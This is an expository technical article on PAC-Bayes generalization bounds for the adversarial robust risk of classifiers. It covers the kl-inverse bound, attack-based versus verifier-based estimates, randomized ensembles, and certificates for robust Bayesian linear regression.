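# PAC-Bayes bounds on the adversarial risk of deep networks

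## What robust risk is and how a PAC-Bayes bound works

A PAC-Bayes bound on adversarial risk is a statistical upper limit on how often a trained classifier will be wrong on new inputs after an attacker has slightly altered each one. It can be computed from the training data alone. The bound combines research on adversarial examples with PAC-Bayes theory. Research on adversarial examples grew rapidly from 2013, when researchers found that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an image could make an accurate neural network misclassify it. PAC-Bayes theory dates from the late 1990s and bounds the error of randomized classifiers on unseen data. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that the bound holds with high probability over the draw of the data and limits the error rather than giving its exact value.

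### Adversarial examples and robust risk

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that a network classified correctly and used an optimization procedure to search for a very small change that would produce a wrong answer. For every network and image they tried, they found one that was hard to see. Random noise does far less damage. On MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, adversarial distortions with a standard deviation of about 0.06 (pixels run from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy to 0%, while Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but left accuracy at 51%. Szegedy and colleagues described the harmful inputs as low-probability pockets around an ordinary image, which random sampling near the image rarely hits. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014),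 in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, defined the perturbations as "small but intentionally worst-case".

To make "small" precise, one has to list the changes an attacker may make. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated this as the first step toward any guarantee. The list is the perturbation set, and for an input $x$ it is usually a ball of radius $\varepsilon$:

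$$B(x)=\{x' : \|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon\}.$$

Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, every pixel may change by up to $\varepsilon$. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, $\varepsilon$ limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, so an attacker can concentrate the change on a few pixels. A common setting for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, is $\ell_\infty$ with $\varepsilon=8/255$, or eight of the 255 steps on a pixel's brightness scale. These balls are only a rough stand-in for the changes a person would not notice. A person might not notice a slight rotation, for instance, but it can change many pixels by more than $\varepsilon$ and so fall outside the ball.

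Write $D$ for the unknown distribution that produces examples $(x,y)$, an input with its correct label. A classifier $h$ then has a clean risk and a robust risk:

$$R(h)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[h(x)\ne y\big],\qquad R_{\mathrm{rob}}(h)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\exists\,x'\in B(x): h(x')\ne y\big].$$

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) defined robust error this way in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) use the same definition in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* and let $B$ be any map from inputs to sets, so the sets need not be balls. The definition compares the classifier's prediction with the true label, not with its original prediction. An unperturbed image that the network misclassifies therefore also counts as a robust error, so robust risk can never be lower than clean risk.

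Replacing the probability over $D$ by an average over $n$ training examples gives the empirical robust risk:

$$\hat R_{\mathrm{rob}}(h)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{x'\in B(x_i)}\mathbf 1\{h(x')\ne y_i\}.$$

The robust generalization gap is $R_{\mathrm{rob}}(h)-\hat R_{\mathrm{rob}}(h)$. Population error can't be computed directly in either the clean or the robust case. Training error is easy to compute in the clean case but difficult in the robust case, because finding the maximum over $B(x_i)$ is a hard optimization problem for a deep network.

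The gap between robust training error and robust test error can be large. Schmidt and colleagues trained networks adversarially, on inputs that an attack had already perturbed. On MNIST, the two errors stayed close, and robust accuracy reached about 90%. On CIFAR-10, the network classified every training image correctly even under attack, but its accuracy on test images was only 47% under attack, compared with about 87% on unaltered images. Most of the failure to generalize was therefore specific to the attack. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) plots CIFAR-10 runs in which robust test accuracy peaks and then declines as training continues, while robust training error keeps falling. This effect, known as robust overfitting, is more severe at $\varepsilon=8/255$ than at $2/255$. Low robust training error on its own is thus weak evidence of low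 robust risk, and a bound on robust risk may have to account for a large gap between the two.

### The PAC-Bayes theorem

Training error tends to underestimate true error because training selects weights that fit the training examples. A PAC-Bayes bound accounts for this selection by comparing two probability distributions over network weights. The analyst fixes the prior $P$ without using the data that will enter the bound, then chooses the posterior $Q$ after seeing that data. $Q$ is typically a Gaussian centered at the trained weights, but it can be any distribution and, despite its name, need not come from Bayes' rule.

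The classifier that the theorem covers is the Gibbs classifier, which draws fresh weights from $Q$ for each prediction. Its true risk is $R(Q)=\mathbb E_{h\sim Q}[R(h)]$ and its training error is $\hat R(Q)=\mathbb E_{h\sim Q}[\hat R(h)]$. Langford and Seeger proved the central result in 2001, and Maurer (2004), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, tightened it to the form now in common use. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1 and the sample holds $n\ge 8$ independent examples from $D$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the sample, for all posteriors $Q$ at once,

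$$R(Q)\;\le\;\mathrm{kl}^{-1}\!\left(\hat R(Q),\;\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{n}\right).$$

The outer function works on error rates. For an observed rate $q$ and a candidate true rate $p$, the quantity

$$\mathrm{kl}(q\|p)=q\ln\frac qp+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

is zero when the two agree and grows as $p$ rises above $q$. The kl inverse, $\mathrm{kl}^{-1}(q,c)=\sup\{p:\mathrm{kl}(q\|p)\le c\}$, is the largest true error rate compatible with the observed one under a budget $c$. It has no closed formula, but a few steps of numerical root-finding give it.

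The second argument, the budget, consists mainly of the KL term. This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\mathbb E_Q[\ln(dQ/dP)]$, which measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. If both are Gaussians with the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, centred on weights $w$ and $w_0$, it equals $\|w-w_0\|^2/(2\sigma^2)$. The KL term is therefore small when training moves the weights only a little compared with the noise they can tolerate. The confidence parameter $\delta$ appears inside a logarithm, so it adds little to the budget.

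The bound holds for all posteriors at once, which gives it much of its practical value. The analyst can look at the data, try many posteriors and keep the one with the smallest bound, without any further correction.

Unlike the posterior $Q$, the prior $P$ must not depend on the sample, and Maurer's short proof shows why. For one fixed classifier $h$, he proves that the average of $\exp(n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat R(h)\|R(h)))$ over random samples is at most $2\sqrt n$. The same limit holds after averaging over classifiers drawn from $P$, provided the two averages can be swapped, which requires that $P$ not depend on the sample. Moving from $P$ to $Q$ then adds a $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ term, and Markov's inequality turns the statement about an average into one that holds with probability $1-\delta$. If an analyst ignored the condition and set $P$ equal to the trained posterior, the KL term would be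 zero, and the formula would give an unjustified guarantee that test error is close to training error.

One can legitimately give the prior some knowledge of the task by training it on one part of the data and computing the bound on the rest. García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, are sceptical of this on harder problems. They point to earlier CIFAR-10 results in which the posterior stayed close to such a prior and was no more accurate. In their view, the method had in those cases become an ordinary train-test split with added complexity.

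### Non-vacuous bounds and the square-root form

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a bound of 1 or more carries no information. A bound below 1 is called non-vacuous. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for the clean error of deep stochastic networks. Their bounds ranged from 0.161 to 0.223 on a two-class version of MNIST, where test error was about 0.03. Alquier, in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021), calls the result a milestone because earlier PAC-Bayes work on neural networks, dating back to 2002, had not produced tight bounds for deep ones.

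The network for which Dziugaite and Roy obtained their lowest bound makes a good worked example. It had 471,000 parameters and 55,000 training images. The KL term came to 5,144 and the training error of the randomized network to 0.028. With $\delta=0.025$ the logarithmic term adds about 10, so the budget is roughly $5{,}154/55{,}000\approx0.094$. The largest $p$ with $\mathrm{kl}(0.028\|p)\le0.094$ is about 0.161, which matches the bound they report. (They used an earlier version of the theorem with slightly different constants, and the difference is negligible here.)

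Many papers use a simpler formula. Pinsker's inequality, $\mathrm{kl}(q\|p)\ge2(p-q)^2$, gives

$$R(Q)\le\hat R(Q)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

On the same numbers, the square-root form gives about 0.24, while the kl inverse gives 0.161. The square-root form is loosest near zero training error, where it gives $\sqrt{c/2}$ and the kl inverse is close to the budget $c$. With $c=0.01$, these are about 0.07 and 0.01. The square-root form is still used because it is explicit and easy to differentiate. Dziugaite and Roy minimized it during training, then switched to the kl inverse for the final figure.

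Requiring a bound below 1 is a weak test, because the kl inverse is always below 1 unless the training error is itself 1. Dziugaite and Roy also trained a network on random labels, where no learning is possible, and the square-root form gave a bound of 1.352. The kl inverse gives about 0.99 from the same figures, which is technically non-vacuous but worthless. It is better to compare a bound with the error of random guessing, which is 0.5 for two balanced classes and 0.9 for ten.

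### Which classifier the guarantee covers

A Gibbs classifier is odd to deploy because it can give different answers to two queries with the same image. Its robust risk also depends on whether the attacker chooses a perturbation before or after the classifier draws its weights. Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues (2024), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks*, define this risk by drawing the weights first and then taking the worst perturbation for that draw. This assumes that the attacker knows the draw. An attacker who had to choose beforehand could do no better, so the definition does not understate the risk from such an attacker.

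The majority vote removes the randomness. *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness* (Viallard, Vidot and colleagues, 2021) writes it for two classes as $H_Q(x)=\mathrm{sign}\,\mathbb E_{h\sim Q}[h(x)]$, where each classifier votes with the weight that $Q$ assigns to it. If the vote is wrong on an input, classifiers holding at least half the weight must be wrong there, so the vote's risk is at most twice the Gibbs risk. The argument also works for robust error, and Hanneke and Shaeiri use it in one of their proofs. If a perturbation fools the vote, it also fools at least half of the voters.

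The factor of two is a worst case, and in practice voting usually reduces the error. García-Pérez and colleagues trained a small fully connected network on ten-class MNIST and certified a clean Gibbs error of at most 33.5%. On test data, the Gibbs classifier erred on 16.3% of images and an ensemble of sampled networks on 9.3%. Doubling the Gibbs bound guarantees only that the vote's error is at most 67%, so the vote has a weaker guarantee despite its lower test error.

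Most people use a single deterministic network, for which the theorem gives no direct guarantee. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) shows that when the posterior puts all its mass on one predictor $f$, the KL term becomes $-\ln P(f)$. This can be small enough for a useful bound when $P$ covers a finite list of predictors. Under a Gaussian prior over real-valued weights, any single point has probability zero, so the KL term is infinite. García-Pérez and colleagues measured the network at the centre of their posterior, which misclassified 9.6% of test images, but their 0.335 certificate does not apply to that network.

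One way around this is to require the network to classify the training data correctly by a large enough margin that small random changes to the weights cannot change its predictions. *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* (2026) takes this approach. It measures the gap of a deterministic classifier against a stricter training error based on the robust margin, which is the smallest lead of the correct class over the other classes anywhere in the perturbation set. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) works outside PAC-Bayes and bounds the clean error of single trained networks without changing them.

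### Proofs, measurements and certificates

People use the word "robust" for three quite different kinds of result.

A verifier is a procedure that proves robustness. For example, it might prove that changing a particular image by less than 0.5 in Euclidean distance cannot change the network's prediction. This proof applies only to that image and involves no distribution or training sample. It also does not establish that the prediction is correct.

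A measured robust test accuracy, such as "60% of test images are still correctly classified under attack", differs from a PAC-Bayes bound. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) defines robust accuracy this way and uses AutoAttack, a bundle of several strong attacks, for its most reliable estimate. A failed attack doesn't show that an image is safe because, as Mądry and colleagues point out, one can never be certain that an attack has found the most harmful perturbation. Apart from sampling error, the measured robust error is therefore a lower estimate of the true robust error, and it can rise when someone invents a better attack. Hanneke and Shaeiri note that stronger or adaptive attacks later broke many heuristic defences.

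The same caution applies to a measured robust generalization gap. *Adaptive Causal Alignment* computes this gap as robust training accuracy minus robust test accuracy under one fixed attack. A weak attack overstates both accuracies, so the measured gap can be larger or smaller than the true one.

A population certificate computed from training data might guarantee that, with probability at least 97.5% over the draw of the training set, robust risk is at most 0.4. This bound covers every attack within the perturbation set, including undiscovered ones. It applies to the average risk over fresh examples from the same distribution as the training data, so it doesn't identify which examples are vulnerable. If the distribution shifts after deployment, the guarantee no longer applies.

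Running a verifier on held-out images and adding a standard allowance for sampling error also gives a population certificate, without PAC-Bayes. For clean error, which needs only a count of mistakes and no verifier, Dziugaite and Roy report that this method gives an upper limit of about 3% on networks for which their PAC-Bayes bounds were 16 to 22%. The reasons to use PAC-Bayes are therefore advantages other than tightness. Mustafa and colleagues name two: the certificate needs no separate test set, and the bound can guide the network's training.

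## Putting the worst-case loss into the bound

Maurer's theorem covers any loss that lies between 0 and 1 and depends on one hypothesis and one example. The 0-1 loss still qualifies when an attacker chooses the input. For a classifier $h$ and an example $(x,y)$, let

$$\ell_{\mathrm{rob}}(h,(x,y))=\max_{x'\in B(x)}\mathbf 1\{h(x')\neq y\}.$$

The maximum runs over a whole ball of inputs, but the ball depends only on $x$, so no other example enters. If the examples are independent, their worst-case losses are independent too, and the expected loss is the robust risk. Maurer's proof needs nothing more. Writing $R_{\mathrm{rob}}(Q)$ and $\hat R_{\mathrm{rob}}(Q)$ for the averages of the robust risk and the empirical robust risk over $h\sim Q$, we get, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for all posteriors at once,

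$$R_{\mathrm{rob}}(Q)\le\mathrm{kl}^{-1}\!\left(\hat R_{\mathrm{rob}}(Q),\ \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{n}\right).$$

*Non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds for Models under Adversarial Corruptions* (Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues, 2023) starts from this inequality. The budget is the same as in the clean case and contains neither the radius $\varepsilon$ nor the number of pixels. Some other robust generalization bounds do depend on the input size. Viallard and colleagues point to an earlier bound, based on a different measure of capacity, with an unavoidable polynomial dependence on the input dimension.

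Using the worst-case loss changes only the first argument of the kl inverse. Dziugaite and Roy's budget of about 0.094 turned a clean training error of 0.028 into a bound of 0.161. With the same budget, a robust training error of 0.30 gives a bound of 0.51. The gap between training error and bound grows from 0.13 to 0.21 because the kl inverse adds more to middling error rates than to low ones. A network trained to resist attacks would also usually have a different KL term.

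The substitution works for other PAC-Bayes formulas too. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, prove a version for the worst case of any loss between 0 and $C$:

$$\mathbb E_Q[L_\varepsilon]\le\mathbb E_Q[\hat L_\varepsilon]+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\beta}+\frac{\beta C^2}{8n}.$$

Here $L_\varepsilon$ is the expected worst-case loss, $\hat L_\varepsilon$ is its training average, and $\beta>0$ is a constant that the analyst fixes in advance, typically of order $\sqrt n$. Choosing the best $\beta$ after seeing the data would recover a square-root bound. The cross-entropy loss, which most people use for training, is unbounded, so it requires a further condition on its tails.

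The theory is easy, but $\hat R_{\mathrm{rob}}(Q)$ is hard to compute because it involves an average over infinitely many networks and, for each one, a maximum over infinitely many inputs. We can estimate the average by sampling networks from $Q$, which loosens the bound by a known amount, but the maximum is harder to handle.

### Why an attack gives too low a number

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual way to search for the maximum. It starts from a random point in $B(x)$ and computes the gradient of a smooth loss, such as cross-entropy, with respect to the pixels. It then takes a small step that raises the loss, moves the result back into $B(x)$ if it has left, and repeats this, often a few dozen times. A smooth loss is needed because the gradient of the 0-1 loss is zero almost everywhere.

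The search can miss the most harmful perturbation, so its success rate on the training set, like robust test error measured under attack, is only a lower estimate. The kl inverse increases with its first argument, so putting the success rate into the formula gives a number below the valid bound, by an unknown amount. Suppose harmful perturbations exist for 35% of the training images, PGD finds them for 20%, and the budget is 0.01. The formula then returns 0.26, which is below the robust training error of 0.35, so it can hardly be an upper bound for new data.

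For a fixed attack procedure $A$, the calculation still gives a valid upper bound on how often $A$ will succeed on new images, because $\mathbf 1\{h(A(h,x,y))\ne y\}$ is a bounded loss of one hypothesis and one example, as the theorem requires. The bound does not apply to a better attack. For this reason, Mustafa and colleagues (2024) object to earlier bounds that assume a known attack strategy, since real attackers can choose among many.

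Weak attacks are especially misleading for randomized classifiers, because the attacker has to find an input that fools many networks. In *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) recount that ARC, an attack they had designed for such classifiers, broke a leading randomized defence by large margins. A bound computed for that defence with the older attacks would have been too low.

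Attack-based estimates are still useful for explaining behaviour. To find the cause of robust overfitting, Xu and Zhang track how sharply the training loss curves around the current weights. They estimate that curvature at the perturbations PGD finds and ignore how those perturbations shift as the weights change. These choices are reasonable for a diagnosis, but they yield estimates of terms in a bound rather than a certificate.

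### What a verifier costs

We can count an image as an error unless a verifier proves that every point in $B(x)$ receives the correct label. This counts every image with a harmful perturbation, along with some robust images that the verifier fails to prove robust. The resulting rate is at least $\hat R_{\mathrm{rob}}$, so its kl inverse is a valid bound. The bound remains valid if the verifier has a time limit, because an unfinished proof counts as an error.

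Exact verifiers use the fact that most networks consist of linear maps and ReLU units, which output $\max(0,z)$ and so are linear on either side of zero. A solver for mixed-integer linear programs can introduce a yes-or-no variable for each unit that might switch sides within $B(x)$, then search the combinations for an input that the network misclassifies. With enough time, it either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists. But $k$ undecided units allow up to $2^k$ combinations, so these methods scale poorly to large networks. Verifying several networks together is no easier. *Robustness Verification for Classifier Ensembles* (2020) proves that verifying a set of classifiers against an attacker who may randomize is NP-hard.

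Relaxations give up exactness for speed. The simplest is interval bound propagation, which tracks a box of possible values through the network. If the inputs to a layer lie in a box with midpoint $m$ and half-widths $r$, and the layer computes $Wa+b$, then its outputs lie in the box with midpoint $Wm+b$ and half-widths $|W|r$, where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU unit's output never decreases as its input rises, so applying the ReLU to the two ends of an interval gives the new interval. If, at the last layer, the lowest possible score of the correct class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class, the image is robust. The whole procedure takes about as much computation as two ordinary predictions.

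The boxes are often far too large because they discard the relations between units. Take two hidden units that both equal an input $a$ between 0 and 1, and a final score that is the first minus the second plus 0.5. The score is always 0.5. Interval propagation lets the units vary separately, so it only bounds the score between −0.5 and 1.5 and can't prove that it is positive. In a deep network this slack accumulates from layer to layer. More careful relaxations keep some of the relations, but Mustafa and colleagues note that these relaxations still tend to flag robust inputs as vulnerable when the network is expressive.

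Verification tools improve every year, and a competition tracks them. In the 2025 round, eight teams ran their tools on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks, using hardware of equal cost (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 round again compared tools on scalability and speed (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The standard formats pair one network with a specification to check, but a PAC-Bayes bound needs a result for a whole distribution of networks.

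### Verifying many weight draws

The direct approach is to draw $m$ networks from $Q$ and verify each of them on all $n$ training images. If the average failure rate is $\hat v$, applying the kl inverse again, with divergence at most $\ln(2/\delta')/m$, accounts for the error from sampling the networks, where $\delta'$ is the extra probability one accepts that the bound fails. With $\delta'=0.01$ and 100 draws, a failure rate of 0.30 becomes 0.46 before the KL term is included. On 60,000 images, 100 draws require solving six million verification problems, which would take about eleven years on one machine at a minute each.

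Verifying a random sample takes less computation. The empirical robust risk of the Gibbs classifier is an average over pairs of a training image and a network, so it can be estimated by drawing 10,000 pairs at random, with a fresh network each time, and verifying only those. The allowance for sampling error is then $\ln(2/\delta')/10{,}000$, which raises a failure rate of 0.30 to only about 0.315. At one minute per pair, the verification takes about a week.

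Mustafa and colleagues (2023) raise a second difficulty besides computing time. A verifier can certify only networks that are already robust, and it is hard to make most networks drawn from $Q$ robust. Adding noise to trained weights may barely change clean accuracy and still destroy robustness, or at least prevent the verifier from proving it. They therefore use randomized smoothing, a probabilistic verifier that works on large networks and does not require the original network to be robust.

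Interval propagation can also verify many networks at once, using a box around the weights. *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness* (2021) runs it on one sampled network at a time, but *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) shows that the same procedure works with an interval for each weight as well as for each pixel. If the whole output box lies on the correct side of the decision boundary, every network in the weight box classifies every input in $B(x)$ correctly. Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, add up the posterior probability of weight regions that pass this test. The total is a lower bound on the share of the posterior that is robust at $x$, so one minus the total bounds the Gibbs classifier's robust loss there from above, with no sampling error.

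Their method verified key properties of networks with about 5,000 parameters in under a second. It also gave nontrivial certificates for adversarially trained convolutional networks with 471,000 parameters on a two-class set of traffic signs, with $\varepsilon=2/255$ in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Each certificate covers a single image, so the certificates would have to be averaged over a training set before being used in a PAC-Bayes bound.

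A useful certificate needs weight boxes large enough to hold some of the posterior probability but small enough to verify, which is hard in high dimensions. Suppose the posterior is an independent Gaussian for each of 471,000 weights. A box that extends four standard deviations either side of the mean for every weight contains about one part in $10^{13}$ of the posterior. Extending it to five standard deviations raises this to 76%, but the interval bounds must then hold for every combination of weights in a much larger box.

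### The order of maximum and average

In the bound above, the attacker picks a perturbation after seeing which network the Gibbs classifier has drawn. Much of the literature on randomized defences reverses this order. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021) defines the risk through the perturbation that maximizes the expected error, so the attacker must choose one perturbation before the draw. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) states that this requires the draw to be independent of the input, so that no attacker can influence it.

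For a single example, three quantities are easy to confuse:

- the Gibbs robust loss, $G=\mathbb E_{h\sim Q}\max_{x'\in B(x)}\mathbf 1\{h(x')\neq y\}$
- the largest average loss, $A=\max_{x'\in B(x)}\mathbb E_{h\sim Q}\mathbf 1\{h(x')\neq y\}$
- the vote's robust loss, $V=\max_{x'\in B(x)}\mathbf 1\{H_Q(x')\neq y\}$

Three voters of equal weight are enough to pull them apart. Suppose each has one weak spot in $B(x)$, and the weak spots do not overlap:

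| Perturbation | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Share wrong | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\delta_1$ | wrong | right | right | 1/3 | right |
| $\delta_2$ | right | wrong | right | 1/3 | right |
| $\delta_3$ | right | right | wrong | 1/3 | right |
| any other | right | right | right | 0 | right |

An attacker who sees the draw can always fool the chosen voter, so $G=1$. An attacker who must choose a perturbation before the draw succeeds a third of the time, so $A=1/3$. No perturbation fools two voters at once, so $V=0$. If every example looked like this, a bound on the Gibbs robust risk could never fall below 1, even though the majority vote would be perfectly robust.

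The lowest value that $A$ can take here is 1/3. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that if $M$ classifiers have individual robust risks $\eta_1\le\dots\le\eta_M$, then a random choice among them, with any probabilities, has a risk of at least $\min_k\eta_k/k$ and at most $\eta_M$ against an attacker who must choose the perturbation before the classifier is drawn. For three voters that an attacker can always fool individually, these bounds are 1/3 and 1, and the risk is 1 when a single perturbation fools all three.

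Real networks are closer to the upper limit, because a perturbation that fools one network tends to fool others. Dbouk and Shanbhag trained a small residual network adversarially on CIFAR-10 and measured 42.0% robust accuracy at $\varepsilon=8/255$. Choosing at random among that network and four others, trained the same way from different starting points, raised this to 45.8%. If the five were about equally robust on their own, $G$ averages about 58% and $A$ about 54%, while the theoretical minimum for $A$ is under 12%. These figures come from an attack, so the true errors may be higher. Networks drawn from a narrow Gaussian around one set of weights probably share even more weak spots, in which case the order of maximum and average would matter less for them.

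The factor of two between the vote and the Gibbs classifier passes through $A$. A perturbation that fools the vote also fools at least half the weight, so $V\le2A$. For any fixed $x'$, a voter's loss at $x'$ is at most that voter's own maximum over $B(x)$, and averaging over voters and then maximizing over $x'$ gives $A\le G$. Taking expectations over fresh examples turns $V\le2A\le2G$ into

$$R_{\mathrm{rob}}(H_Q)\le2\,R_{\mathrm{rob}}(Q).$$

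The argument works for any number of classes. The factor cannot be smaller in general, because if one perturbation fools exactly half the weight and ties count as errors, then $G=1/2$ and $V=1$. The example with three voters shows that no inequality holds in the other direction.

Since $A$ lies between $V/2$ and $G$, it would be the better quantity to bound. The substitution argument doesn't apply to it directly, because the perturbation that maximizes the average depends on the whole of $Q$, so $A$ is not an average over $Q$ of a loss that each hypothesis has by itself. Viallard and colleagues have the same problem when they sample perturbations, and there too they use each voter's own maximum.

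The factor of two also fails for the common alternative of averaging the networks' predicted probabilities instead of taking a vote. Suppose 90% of the networks give the correct one of two classes a probability of 0.51, and the other 10% give it zero. The average is 0.459, so the combined prediction is wrong although only a tenth of the networks are. Dbouk and Shanbhag make the related point that averaging raw scores can make an ensemble less robust than its worst member. Viallard and colleagues recover the factor for voters with outputs between −1 and 1 by measuring each voter with the linear loss $\tfrac12(1-y\,h(x))$, which also penalizes a correct answer given with low confidence.

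### Linear models, where the maximum has a formula

For a linear model the attacker's problem has an exact solution, so neither attacks nor verifiers are needed. Take the prediction $\theta\cdot x$, the squared loss and perturbations $u$ of Euclidean length at most $\varepsilon$. With $r=y-\theta\cdot x$ for the original residual, the perturbed residual is $r-\theta\cdot u$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $\theta\cdot u$ can take any value from $-\varepsilon\|\theta\|$ to $\varepsilon\|\theta\|$ and no others. The square is largest when the shift pushes the residual further from zero, and so

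$$\max_{\|u\|\le\varepsilon}\big(y-\theta\cdot(x+u)\big)^2=\big(|y-\theta\cdot x|+\varepsilon\|\theta\|\big)^2.$$

The attacker achieves this with $u=-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(r)\,\theta/\|\theta\|$. If the residual is 0.4, the weight vector has length 1, and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the loss rises from 0.16 to 0.25.

The same reasoning shows how random weights can increase the loss under attack. For two classes $y=\pm1$ and the loss $\max(0,-y\,w\cdot x)$, Mustafa and colleagues (2024) derive the worst-case loss $\max(0,\ \varepsilon\|w\|-y\,w\cdot x)$. Adding noise with mean zero to $w$ leaves the average of $w\cdot x$ unchanged but makes $w$ longer. If $w$ has length 1 and each of its 784 coordinates receives noise of standard deviation 0.1, the typical length becomes $\sqrt{1+7.84}\approx3$, so an attacker can shift the score about three times as far. A Gibbs classifier needs noise to keep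 its KL term small, but in this example the same noise increases its robust loss.

Sabanayagam, Tsuchida and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression*, use the squared-loss formula to derive PAC-Bayes certificates with no approximation of the attacker. Their loss is the negative log-likelihood under Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$:

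$$\ell_\varepsilon(\theta,(x,y))=\tfrac12\ln(2\pi\sigma^2)+\frac{(|y-\theta\cdot x|+\varepsilon\|\theta\|)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

They bound both the clean and the worst-case loss on new data for each of two posteriors. The standard Bayes posterior weights each $\theta$ by the prior times $\exp(-\text{total clean loss})$, and the robust posterior replaces the clean loss with the worst-case loss.

If such a posterior $Q$ has density $e^{-L(\theta)}/z$ relative to the prior $P$, where $L$ is the total training loss and $z$ the normalizing constant, then $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=-\mathbb E_Q[L]-\ln z$. The expected training loss and the KL term of the PAC-Bayes bound therefore add up to $-\ln z$, which can be evaluated or bounded using linear algebra.

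The squared loss has no upper limit, so Maurer's theorem doesn't apply. Sabanayagam and colleagues use a version for losses whose fluctuations satisfy a tail condition, and they need several assumptions to establish it:

- The data follow a true linear model, $y=\theta^*\cdot x+\text{noise}$, with Gaussian noise of known variance $\sigma^2$.
- The features have mean zero and $\mathbb E\|x\|^2=\sigma_x^2$.
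- The prior is Gaussian with mean zero and a variance $\sigma_p^2$ below $\sigma^2/(2(\sigma_x^2+\varepsilon^2))$.

Let $X$ be the matrix of training features, with one example per row, and $Y$ the vector of labels. Their derivation for the robust posterior, with the same $\varepsilon$ in training and testing and in $d$ dimensions, leads to

$$\mathbb E_{\theta\sim Q}[R_\varepsilon(\theta)]\le\frac1n\left[\tfrac12\ln\det U_d+\frac{k}{\sigma^2}Y^\top U_n^{-1}Y+\ln\frac1\delta\right]+\frac{s^2}{2(1-c)},$$

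where $R_\varepsilon$ is the expected worst-case loss, $k=1+2n\varepsilon^2\sigma_p^2/\sigma^2$, $U_d=kI+(2\sigma_p^2/\sigma^2)X^\top X$, and $U_n$ is the same with $XX^\top$. The constants are $c=2\sigma_p^2(\sigma_x^2+\varepsilon^2)/\sigma^2$ and $s^2=2\big(cd-c+1+\sigma_x^2\|\theta^*\|^2/\sigma^2\big)$. The published theorem has $1/k$ where this formula has $k$, because the last line of the proof inverts the factor. The published form can't be right: a very large $\varepsilon$ forces $\theta$ towards zero, where the model still pays for the full size of the labels, yet the term that should account for this would vanish.

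The final term is a serious weakness because it contains $\|\theta^*\|$, which is unknown outside simulations, and does not shrink as $n$ grows. Sabanayagam and colleagues tested the certificates on synthetic data with $d=5$, $\sigma^2=1/9$, $\|\theta^*\|^2=0.5$, $\sigma_p^2=0.01$ and between 10 and 10,000 training examples. With $\sigma_x^2=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, those settings make the final term about 7.6. The expected worst-case loss of the true parameter $\theta^*$ is only about 0.5, so no amount of data could bring the certificate close to it. For clean loss, the corresponding term is about 3.2 and the true value is about 0.3.

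For the standard posterior under attack, the certificate has an additional term, $d\varepsilon^2\sigma_p^2/(\sigma^2-2n\varepsilon^2\sigma_p^2)$. The denominator falls as $n$ rises, and the derivation fails when the denominator reaches zero. At the settings above, this happens at about 556 examples, so with a fixed prior the certificate is available only for smaller samples.

Sabanayagam and colleagues also compared the two posteriors on seven real regression datasets, training on 70% of each and setting $\varepsilon=0.1$. The results are test losses rather than certificates, though the formula gives the exact worst-case loss for each sampled $\theta$. With prior variance $1/d$, the robust posterior had the lower worst-case loss on all seven datasets. The largest improvement was on Abalone, where worst-case loss fell from 1.254 to 1.218 while clean loss rose from 1.159 to 1.173. On California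 Housing, worst-case loss fell from 1.191 to 1.177. With prior variance $1/100$, the robust posterior did slightly worse on two of the seven, by less than the reported standard deviations.

The certificates would not cover the runs with prior variance $1/d$. Standardized features have $\mathbb E\|x\|^2=d$, so the limit on the prior variance would require a noise variance above 2, but a standardized label has a total variance of 1.

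## How averaged-perturbation risk relates to worst-case risk

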